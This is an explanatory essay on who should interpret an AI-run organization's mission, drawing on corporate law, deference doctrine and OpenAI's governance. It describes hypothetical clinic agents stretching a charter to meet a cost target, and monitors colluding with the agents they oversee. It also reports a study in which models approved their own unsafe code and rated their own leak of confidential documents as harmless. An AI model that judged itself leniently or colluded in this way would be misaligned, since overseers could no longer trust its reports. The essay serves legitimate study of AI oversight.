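# Separating the interpreter of an AI organization's mission from the agents it constrains

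## What does it mean to separate a mission's interpreter from the agents it binds?

Companies, charities and public bodies often commit themselves, in a charter, trust deed or similar legal text, to a purpose beyond making money. That purpose is the organization's *mission*, and the part of the text that states it is the *purpose clause*. The *operating agents* run the organization from day to day, and the mission should bind them. They have nearly always been human managers, but they can now be AI systems. Sooner or later they want to do something that the mission may not allow, and someone has to decide what the mission requires. The person, body or system that decides is the *interpreter*.

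In many organizations, the operating agents also interpret the mission because no one else is there to do it. Separating the two roles means that someone the agents do not control decides what the mission means.

In a hypothetical case, AI agents run a chain of rural clinics. They hire the nurses, buy the supplies and book the patients. The chain's charter commits it to affordable primary care. The agents now propose to close the buildings and serve every patient by chat, because this would lower the cost per consultation.

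They can reasonably argue that cheaper consultations can mean lower prices, and that a patient who lives an hour from the nearest clinic may get an answer sooner. But nobody can vaccinate a child or draw blood by chat, and some patients have no reliable connection. Cost per consultation can also mislead, because it measures what the chain spends rather than what the patient pays, and it falls even if a patient now needs three chats instead of one visit. Better data would settle part of this, but not whether "primary care" includes a physical examination, which is a question about what the charter means. Someone has to answer that question to decide whether the plan keeps the mission, and the chain needs to settle who that is.

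### Why the words settle few cases

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, has a much broader purpose clause than the clinics. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's application to sell shares to the public, gives the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Suppose the company has finished a model that is very useful and somewhat dangerous. The word "responsible" seems to favor holding it back. But Anthropic has argued, in an account of its governance, that its safety research depends on building frontier models and that commercial success helps to pay for them. By that argument, a profitable release also serves humanity's long-term benefit, so both sides of the dispute can cite the clause. The clause does rule out some actions on any reading, such as selling a model to people who want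 to build a pathogen, but few real disputes are that clear.

The mission's wording also varies, so an interpreter has to know which text is binding before working out what it means. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, which gave the goal as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", a phrase that later versions dropped. When Anthropic welcomed a new trustee, it described its mission as ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI, which differs from the wording of the purpose clause.

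An experiment by He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rough idea of how much readers of such language disagree. They took 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for Claude, rephrased them as requirements, and asked five open language models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the five models did not all agree in more than half of the conversations. For the rule closest to Anthropic's purpose clause, that a reply should "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did not all agree in more than 85% of them.

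It is easy to read too much into that last figure, because a single dissenter counted as disagreement and the judges were mid-sized models that are now well behind the best. Most chatbot conversations also probably have little to do with humanity's benefit, so it may have been unclear whether the rule applied. In a more informative follow-up, the researchers told the judges to read the rules narrowly, broadly, or by one of ten maxims that courts use for statutes. They scored disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all five judges agree and rises as they split. These instructions generally reduced disagreement, but only a few of them did so for the humanity rule.

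Lawyers who draft company charters do not clearly do better. In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2020) read the purpose clauses of 13 mission-driven Delaware companies and judged most of them too vague to serve as a check on conduct. The insurer Lemonade, for example, had pledged to be "the world's most loved insurance company", and they asked whose love it meant. They found only one clause that could be measured objectively, the student lender MPower's "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds". They recommend making the others similarly specific, with concrete goals, stated priorities and public benchmarks.

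More precise wording would help, but it has a drawback, and an interpreter would still be needed. As He and colleagues point out, drafters sometimes choose broad language on purpose because it can adapt to unforeseen circumstances, and whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the institutions that guard against misreading. The clinic charter shows the opposite risk. "Affordable" is the easiest word in it to measure, and the agents have pursued it at the expense of the rest.

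### Four powers

The interpreter of a mission needs four separate powers: to see what the operating agents do, to rule on how the mission applies to it, to order a change, and to enforce the order. For the clinics, the interpreter would need access to the patient records as well as the agents' summary of them. It would rule on whether a chat counts as primary care, and it could order the agents to keep the buildings open. To enforce that order, it would need control of something the agents cannot do without, such as the bank account or their login credentials.

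A body can have one of these powers without the others. A local newspaper can see the clinics closing and say that the charter forbids it, but it has no power beyond that. The same gap appears in software built to judge conduct, which comes in two main kinds.

An *AI monitor* is an AI system that reads the operating agents' actions and uses a written standard to judge or flag them. The monitor receives the standard as text, so whoever controls the monitor can reword the standard without any retraining.

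A *classifier* is a model trained to sort inputs into fixed categories, such as permitted and not permitted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier works from patterns in examples that people have labelled, without ever being given the written policy.

The product OpenAI was announcing reads the policy directly. Given a policy and a piece of content, it returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Developers then decide whether and how to use that conclusion. Such a system could judge the clinic plan a plain breach of the charter, but that judgment alone would not stop the buildings from closing on schedule.

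The power to choose who runs an organization can be just as limited. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, but the board still makes the decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

### The public benefit corporation

Several AI companies have written their missions into a legal form that American states created for the purpose, the *public benefit corporation*. This is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, has offered the form since 2013. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen such Delaware companies that are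 publicly traded or soon will be, and Anthropic is among those about to list.

If the clinic chain were a Delaware public benefit corporation, its directors would have to balance the interests of investors, who gain from cheaper consultations, the interests of patients and nurses, some of whom lose badly, and the charter's promise of affordable primary care, which could support either side. The statute has no rule for weighing these against each other.

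The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter assigns the weighing to the board. Directors satisfy their duties in a balancing decision if they are informed and disinterested and if the decision is "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock does not by itself make a director interested. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how well it has promoted the public benefit, and the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. A board that chose cost per consultation as its standard could therefore report the closure of every clinic as progress.

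Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so the clinics' patients could not sue to enforce the balance. Only stockholders have *standing*, the right to bring a particular claim, to do so. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

The first court ruling on the duties of these directors came in July 2026 and concerned MPower, the lender with the measurable clause. Two of its own lenders offered urgently needed financing on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. According to the complaint, holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, Cook (2026)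 held that such directors have no duty to get the best price in a sale of control, because the law requires them to balance competing interests. He dismissed the suit because the stockholders had not alleged enough to overcome the statutory protection for informed and disinterested directors.

Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that a board which acts in this way, and with a rational purpose, should have significant protection and flexibility. Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, also helped to design Anthropic's trust, so they are close to the subject, but their reading looks right. The stockholders' main complaint was about money, and the case did not depend on whether MPower was keeping to its mission. The court therefore did not interpret the company's purpose clause, which was the clearest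 in Fisch and Davidoff Solomon's sample. Even that clause might have been hard for a judge to apply. Cook's opinion describes the company's mission as helping international students to study in the United States, while the clause that the two professors quoted is about students from low-income backgrounds, so a loan to a rich student from abroad would serve the first purpose but not the second.

Anthropic treats the form as a baseline. It wrote that the form gives directors legal room to weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders.

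### Designs and failures

If the clinic agents should not have the final say, four kinds of interpreter could. A human board can overrule or replace the operating agents. A purpose trust, which exists to pursue a purpose rather than to benefit named people, can hold the right to appoint that board. A court or outside tribunal can rule on the closure once someone with standing brings the dispute to it. An AI monitor can check each of the agents' actions against the charter faster than any committee could.

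Designs that separate the interpreter from the agents can fail in three ways. In self-judging, the operating agents decide for themselves whether they have kept to the mission. In capture, the interpreter comes to serve the agents it is meant to constrain, because they appoint it, pay it, make it dependent on them or control its evidence. In collusion, the monitor and the agents it monitors act together, by agreement or through a shared disposition, so that breaches go unreported.

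### Who runs these organizations now

People still run the leading AI companies. Anthropic's filing lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president, and a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders will carry 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Evidence on boards, trusts and courts as interpreters of an AI company's mission therefore comes from firms with human managers, while evidence on AI monitors comes mostly from experiments.

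Firms run by AI agents are also mainly experiments, many of them by a startup called Andon Labs. The best known, which Anthropic calls Project Vend, began as a vending machine in Anthropic's office. After a year, the startup's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he doubted humans could do much better. Larger jobs have gone less well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café where an AI agent hired the staff and ordered the stock while people made the food. In roughly its first month, the café took in $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, some of it on 3,000 rubber gloves.

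In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results came out in December 2026, three of the strongest available models each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the agents had $1,000 of capital for each business, a bank account, and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and they made a dozen sales in total. They ran for only about three days, so the losses do not prove much about what such agents could do in a year.

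The instructions matter more than the losses for the question of interpretation. Andon Labs told the café's agent to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. These instructions were a small mission of a sort, but Andon Labs was watching and could presumably rewrite them or end the trial at any time, so the people who set the goal kept all four of the interpreter's powers. The clinic agents would work under a charter that someone else wrote, perhaps years earlier, for the benefit of patients who have none of those powers.

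## Should the agents be allowed to judge their own compliance?

If nobody else rules on the clinics' plan to replace their buildings with chat, the agents that proposed it also decide whether it complies with the charter. Lawyers have an old maxim against this, *nemo iudex in sua causa* ("no one should be judge in their own cause"). In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule finds its classic statement in the code of the Roman emperor Justinian. He thinks the maxim is badly overrated, but his account of its history is useful to both sides.

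The leading precedent in English law is Bonham's Case (1610), in which a college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison anyone who practised without a license, and apparently kept part of the fines. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the college's officers were "judges, ministers, and parties" all at once.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave two reasons why people should not judge their own cases. The first is that people presumably act for their own benefit, so they judge their own cases badly. The second is that even if a man were perfectly fit to judge his own case, fairness would give the other side an equal claim to judge it.

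The first reason applies less neatly to AI agents, because they don't profit from fines. They do have targets, though, which come from their training or their instructions, and the clinic agents have been pursuing a lower cost per consultation. If they judge the plan by the same target that led them to propose it, they will probably approve it. Experiments can test whether AI models judge their own work too kindly, and some have been done. But the second reason would remain whatever the experiments found, because the patients could accept that the agents read charters accurately and still ask why the agents' reading of "primary care" should prevail over their own.

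### The interpreter as lawgiver

The maxim is about biased verdicts. Benjamin Hoadly, Bishop of Bangor, made a bolder claim in *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ*, a sermon he preached before George I in 1717. He argued that anyone with absolute authority to interpret a law is "truly the Law-giver, to all Intents and Purposes", whoever first wrote it. He was attacking the idea that any churchman could settle what Christ's laws meant.

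People who quote the remark tend to leave out what Hoadly says next. He accepted that human societies sometimes have to let others interpret their laws, and he saw no great harm in it, because the legislators are still there to see what is going on and can take the interpretation back. But Christ does not step in to correct his interpreters, so churchmen with absolute authority would be ruling a kingdom of their own.

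On this argument, the danger of letting the clinic agents interpret the charter depends on whether its founders can still correct them. If the founders watch what happens and can amend the text, the agents' reading is provisional. If the founders have died, sold the clinic, or cannot follow the thousands of decisions the agents make each day, a ruling that chat counts as primary care amends the charter without a vote. Missions are especially vulnerable to this because people write them to last.

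### Vague rules and the agencies that read them

In 1996 the law professor John Manning added an argument about incentives. American government agencies write detailed rules under the statutes Congress passes, and they also interpret those rules. Since a 1945 Supreme Court case about wartime price controls, courts had often accepted an agency's reading of its own rule unless the reading was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation".

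Manning argued, in Kovvali's (2013) summary, that an agency can give itself power and flexibility by issuing vague rules. To make a binding rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. It must repeat that procedure to change a precise rule, but it can announce a new interpretation of a vague one without notice, and a court will probably uphold it. But Manning also noted, in a passage that Nielson (2023) quotes, that agencies may skip rulemaking and decide matters case by case, so filling out a vague rule case by case arguably gives them only discretion they already had.

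The courts did not take Manning's advice. A year later, in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the Supreme Court unanimously restated the rule of deference, now called *Auer* deference. Justice Elena Kagan recounted the facts in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019). Salaried police captains could not claim overtime, but captains did not count as salaried if their pay was "subject to" deductions for poor conduct. Their police department's manual said the department might dock their pay for misconduct. Four appeals courts had held that such a manual was enough to make pay "subject to" deductions, while two had required evidence of actual deductions. The agency gave its own answer in a brief that the justices had requested, and they deferred to it.

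Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the *Auer* opinion and later turned against it, largely because of Manning's article. By 2011 he was arguing that deference encouraged agencies to write vague rules so that they could later do as they pleased.

The issue arose again in *Kisor*. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, first applied for disability benefits in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused because its psychiatrist found no post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2006 the department accepted the diagnosis but would not backdate the payments. Backdating depended on whether some newly found service records were "relevant". The department's appeals board held that they were not, because they confirmed that Kisor had been in a particular battle, which nobody had disputed. An appeals court found both sides' readings of "relevant" reasonable and deferred to the board.

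The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider the case. Five justices kept the doctrine, mainly out of respect for precedent, but added conditions. Judges may defer only if the rule is still ambiguous after they have tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must be reasonable, be official, and draw on the agency's expertise. It must also reflect considered judgment, so a "convenient litigating position" does not qualify, and judges should be wary of any new reading that takes people by surprise.

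Some of this also applies to AI agents. Courts don't defer to an agency's interpretation of a rule that merely paraphrases the statute, because the agency has added no expertise. By the same logic, the clinic agents could not gain authority over the charter by copying "affordable primary care" into their operating manual and then interpreting the manual. The government's own lawyer also doubted that the ruling against Kisor expressed the department's considered view, since about 100 board members, each acting alone, issue roughly 80,000 decisions a year that set no precedent. AI agents could easily make more decisions than that, and an outside reader would have little reason to treat each one as the organization's settled position.

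Four of the five justices also answered Manning directly. They found "no real evidence" that agencies write vague rules to exploit them, and they thought agencies had stronger incentives to write clear ones. Regulators want people to comply, which is easier when a rule is clear, and the businesses they regulate press for precision. Courts are also more likely to rule against an agency when its rule is vague, and the next administration can reinterpret such a rule.

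The best evidence supports them. In *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, Walters (2019) analyzed the language of federal rules from 1982 to 2016 and found no measurable increase in vagueness in response to *Auer*. By one measure, the rules became more specific.

Agents that judge their own compliance can do harm. The pressure that keeps agencies honest comes mostly from outsiders, such as judges who may rule against them and regulated firms that have lawyers. An AI-run organization that judges its own compliance has removed the judges, and its patients are not organized to challenge it as a trade association would be.

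An interpreter can also benefit from a gap that nobody left on purpose, as one of Walters's examples illustrates. In 2000 the Department of Education allowed schools to have separate restrooms for each sex, without mentioning transgender students. More than a decade later, it issued a letter that filled the gap, and an appeals court deferred to the letter. Planned or not, the gap in the old rule left the department free to choose how to fill it. Most purpose clauses are vague, so the clinic agents would have the same freedom even though they did not write their charter.

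Even *Kisor*, about as friendly to self-interpretation as American courts have recently been, does not let agencies judge themselves. Kagan insisted that courts keep the final authority to approve or reject an agency's reading. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wanted to abandon the doctrine, objected that it made judges set aside their own view of the law for that of an official who might be a party to the case. Both assumed that someone outside the agency would review its reading, though they disagreed about how much weight the reviewer should give it.

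### Vermeule's reply

Vermeule calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth". Legislators set their own salaries, judges hear cases about judicial pay, and agencies write rules, bring cases under them, and decide those cases. He thinks a principle with so many exceptions amounts to a reminder that impartiality is sometimes valuable.

He argues in part that self-judging is often unavoidable. Someone must have the last word, and whoever has it decides how far their own power extends. When a court strikes down a law because the legislature exceeded its authority, it is also ruling on its own authority to strike down laws. If the clinics moved the decision to a board, the board would likewise judge its own powers. That would still be a smaller problem than the one the clinics have now, because the board would not be ruling on a plan it had drawn up itself.

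An impartial judge may also cost too much. Small tennis tournaments hire referees only for the last few rounds, so players in earlier rounds call the lines on their own side of the net. This works tolerably well while each player fears that the other will retaliate for a bad call. The calls get worse near the end of a match, when there is less time to retaliate.

A judge chosen for having no stake in a field may also know very little about it, because people who understand a field usually have some stake in it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a state medical board that investigated doctors, charged them and then decided their cases, much the same arrangement that Coke had condemned in 1610. The justices thought a ban on combining these roles would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

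Waiting for outside approval can sometimes take too long. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though they might be the president's own accomplices, arguing that a quick offer of pardon could end a rebellion. Convening the legislature to approve one would take time, and "the loss of a week, a day, an hour, may sometimes be fatal".

The outsider may also get the mission wrong. James Landis, who defended the American regulatory agencies of the 1930s, complained that judges had distorted the statute that created the Federal Trade Commission to fit their own ideas, which tended to date from an earlier era. A retired judge on the clinics' tribunal might assume that primary care needs a waiting room because his family doctor had one years ago. The agents might have better evidence about what helps a patient who lives an hour away.

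Cost and delay are much weaker reasons to let agents judge their own compliance when the agents are AI systems. A tournament cannot afford a line judge on every court, but a second AI system can read every important decision within minutes, usually for far less than a human committee would charge. The argument from knowledge is more serious, because the clinic agents have seen the appointment records and may know that one building has had no nurse since March.

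But the agents' knowledge is a reason to hear them, not to let them rule on their own compliance. Under *Kisor*, an interpreter can give their view a lot of weight on questions they understand best, such as how many patients lack a reliable connection, and much less on what the charter's authors meant by "care". Vermeule records an objection to this kind of division, which is that insiders know some things from experience that they cannot easily put into words. Defenders of letting legislators draw their own districts have made this argument about local knowledge. It has less force for AI agents because all their messages and actions can be logged, although a log that large is difficult to review.

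Vermeule also suggests leaving a decision with the interested party but changing the rules for making it. The framers of the US Constitution let each house of Congress expel its own members, but required a two-thirds vote so that a bare majority could not purge its opponents. For the clinics, a comparable safeguard might be a 60-day delay before any building closes. But a delay is useful only if someone outside can act during it, so it can supplement an independent interpreter but not replace one.

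### How AI models judge their own work

Whether self-judging is worth its risks depends partly on how biased the judge is. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in AI models by keeping the action the same and changing how it appeared in the conversation. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken.

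The main experiments used four datasets, two on coding and two on the use of software tools:

- In the first coding task, a model received a description of a real software problem with the relevant files, wrote a fix, and rated how likely it was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether the fix worked.
- In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code, supposedly from its maintainers, that called for insecure programming. They kept only the fixes in which the model had obeyed, and asked it to rate the security risk or to say whether the fix should be approved.
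- One tool-use dataset had 200 prewritten situations, half of them phishing or scam emails and the rest a mixture that included fake malware warnings and genuine system notices.
- In the other, an AI assistant that was about to lose its job to a replacement could forward a company's confidential documents to outsiders.

The models rated each action in up to three formats. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the second, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

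All ten models were more lenient toward their own actions in at least some tasks. Khullar and colleagues could check the accuracy of the ratings only in the first coding task, where tests showed which fixes worked. They measured it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one (1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing). AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the fix was the model's own earlier message, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the fix in one reply.

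The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 matters because the extra leniency went mainly to wrong fixes, while ratings of working code rose less. This is especially bad for a monitor, whose job is to catch the bad cases.

The effect on decisions could be larger. In one setting, a monitor was five times more likely to approve unsafe code that followed the planted comments when it had written the code itself earlier. In the test with confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just sent the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more before answering did not consistently help.

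In the coding tasks, models' bias toward their own actions appeared mostly when a model had really produced an action and then judged it in the same conversation. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code, rather than that another model had, usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale. When the researchers inserted another model's code as though it were the rater's own earlier message, AUROC stayed at 0.99. In the set of 200 prewritten situations, however, ratings shifted even though the model had not chosen the actions.

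Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to the way people defend a choice because they have already made it, but they do not know what causes it inside the models. The effect can make tests of monitors misleading. Developers often test monitors on a fixed collection of examples that other models or people produced, where a self-checking monitor can look nearly perfect. In use, the monitor would be judging its own work and would do worse.

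The tasks were short and simple, and nobody has yet measured the bias over weeks of continuous work. The bias was also weaker and less consistent when models judged essays or answers to questions. None of the tasks involved judging whether an action kept to an organization's mission. The bias could be larger or smaller in such judgments, and it would be harder to detect, because no software test can show whether chat counts as primary care.

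### What a fresh conversation leaves in place

Part of the remedy is easy to implement. The chain can copy the plan and the relevant records into a new conversation and ask there whether the plan complies with the charter, instead of asking the clinic agents at the end of their planning session. The main drawback is that the model has to process the text again. Any organization that relies on AI agents to check themselves should do at least this. The agents' expertise is not a good argument against it, since the fresh copy has the same abilities and can see the same records.

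Earlier research suggests that some favoritism would remain after the move. Khullar and colleagues review several studies of self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own output over alternatives. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognize its own writing and linked this ability to a preference for that writing. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) attributed the preference to models giving higher scores to text they find predictable, as they do their own. A model's own text would be just as predictable to it in a new conversation. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that the preference extends to other models of the same family, so the clinics might not avoid it by switching to a smaller or newer version of the same system.

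Self-preference is sometimes justified, because a strong model's own answers may be better. But Chen and colleagues (2025), who used questions with checkable answers, found that it did the most harm when the model was wrong. Tsui and colleagues (2025) found that models corrected mistakes from other sources but missed identical ones in their own output.

A fresh copy also has the same training as the agents. If they overlooked patients without an internet connection when they drew up the closure plan, the copy may well overlook those patients too. A model from another developer would be better, although different models can also share errors. The instructions matter as much as the model. A copy told to keep costs down has the agents' target as well as their abilities, and a copy that reads only their summary of the plan sees only what they chose to include.

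None of this affects Hobbes's second reason. Even if the fresh copy were right 99 times in 100, the patients would still be living under a charter whose meaning the agents and their copy had settled between them, with nobody else to ask.

The agents should therefore check their own work, as the tennis players do, but they should not make the final ruling on decisions that are disputed or hard to undo. Sending every order for gloves to an outside interpreter makes little sense. Closing the buildings is different, because the nurses will find other jobs and a ruling may come too late to reopen the clinics. Someone other than the agents has to draw the line between the two kinds of decision, ideally in terms as plain as "any closure of a clinic". Agents that could draw it themselves might classify the whole plan as routine changes to the appointment system.

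## Can a human board hold the power to interpret?

Most companies already have a board of directors that could rule on the mission in place of the operating agents. Boards seldom announce what a purpose clause means, but they interpret it when they make decisions under it. If the clinics' directors refuse to let the agents close the buildings, they have decided that chat alone is not primary care, even if the minutes record only a vote on the budget.

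When a board approves or refuses a plan, it settles one case. Appointing and removing executives has a wider effect, because a chief executive makes many smaller decisions about the mission that never reach the board. A board can also delegate a subject to a committee of a few directors who have time to learn it properly and may have authority to decide on the board's behalf.

With these tools, a board can rule on a plan, order a change and dismiss anyone who disobeys. It is much less able to see what the operating agents do, because most directors have other jobs, meet only occasionally and rely on papers that management prepares.

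### Why courts leave a board's reading alone

American judges rarely overturn a board's decisions. Under the *business judgment rule*, a judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Unless a challenger rebuts that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, the judge asks only whether the decision had some rational purpose. The usual justification is that judges know less about business than directors do, and that directors who feared a lawsuit over every failure would take too few risks.

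The law on public benefit corporations similarly protects decisions that balance profit against the mission, which is why MPower's stockholders lost. A judge would still enforce a definite term in a charter, such as a rule that patients must vote on closures. But judges would probably let the directors decide whether chat serves "affordable primary care". That is more deference than *Kisor* allows agencies.

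The rule would equally protect directors who kept every building open at the investors' expense and directors who studied the closure plan carefully and approved all of it. The patients therefore depend much more on who the directors are and what they know than on any judge.

### The removal of Sam Altman

The best-known clash between a mission-bound board and its chief executive happened at OpenAI. The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it grow, which the nonprofit controlled. The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without investors' approval.

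OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the employee revolt and investor pressure that followed. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the board's decision.

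OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove the chief executive without anyone's permission, and it did so. But it could not run the company without the staff's work and the investors' money. Much of the company's value lay in employees who could have joined a competitor the following week, so the staff had something close to a veto, although no charter gave them one.

A board gets much of its information from the chief executive, so directors who stop trusting him also lose much of the evidence they would need to convince anyone else. The OpenAI board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid" gave employees little to weigh against their own experience of him.

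The episode does not prove that a board cannot stop a dangerous product. If the review is right, the directors were not enforcing an interpretation of the mission. The episode also did not show whether staff would have supported the directors if they had acted on a specific, documented danger, and some employees might well have.

The history is still in dispute. In May 2026 Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that three witnesses at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. The witnesses were one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, a former safety employee, and an expert on nonprofit governance.

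### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with the same mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out.

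The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove any of them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that had campaigned against the original plan, notes that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the foundation would choose the replacements. The foundation owned 26% of the company when the deal closed, so if each share carries one vote, the other owners would need about nine-tenths of their own shares to reach two-thirds. Investors could punish individual directors, but they could not easily take over the board.

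On most questions, the company's directors balance profit against the mission, like those of any public benefit corporation. On safety and security, the memorandum requires them to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. This simplifies their task, but a director could still argue, as Anthropic has, that revenue from a release pays for safety research and so serves the mission.

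The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases its models. Under the memorandum, it has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can order changes, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Management therefore cannot end a dispute by showing that it followed its own rules.

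Whoever applies the phrase "safety and security" decides which disputes reach the committee. In its next review, Not For Private Gain (2026) complained that OpenAI had published neither its interpretation of the phrase nor the contract that gives the committee its approval right. The clinics would have the same problem if the agents could decide what counted as a closure.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the committee oversees ordinary release decisions but does not make them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or his designee makes the final decision. The framework covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Models with "High" capabilities in biology and chemistry,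 cybersecurity or AI self-improvement need safeguards before release, and those with "Critical" capabilities also need them during development.

Management also writes most of the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California and European law, lets executives and senior staff propose changes and puts the legal department in charge of that process. The committee receives material changes "for oversight".

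The people who run OpenAI interpret the mission first, and the committee can overrule them in particular cases. This is a sensible use of a few directors' time, provided the directors hear about the cases that matter.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

After the reorganization, every foundation director except one also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said this would "avoid fragmented governance". A year later, the critics' scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) counted 11 foundation directors, nine of whom sat on both boards.

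Some fragmentation is useful if one board is supposed to check the other. A director who approves a plan for the company and then reviews it for the foundation is judging their own decision, much as Coke's physicians did. If the foundation wanted to replace the company's whole board, most of the foundation's directors would have to vote to dismiss themselves. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

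Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, was originally the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. The memorandum requires the committee's chair to sit only on the foundation's board but lets the chair observe the company's board meetings. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a panel of four, so the other three members served on both boards at the time.

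The memorandum also gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only the foundation. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano and put him on the safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Few outside directors could question the company's engineers as closely as he can, and that probably matters more for this job than his past employment at OpenAI. But the directors who serve only the foundation hold just two of 11 seats, so they cannot outvote the rest.

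The foundation's wealth also ties it to the company. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the value of its stake at the end of 2025, a year when it made about $41 million in grants. The foundation will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this would reward speed when the public might need caution. Even a foundation director who owns no shares would know that a long delay could shrink the foundation's wealth.

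### Has the committee used its power?

The committee has used its power, at least in a mild form. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed other models, and that the committee had met no pushback.

This is better evidence than the wording of any agreement, because it shows that the committee does more than receive briefings. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee made the two requests. Nobody resisted the requests, so they do not show what would happen if Altman refused.

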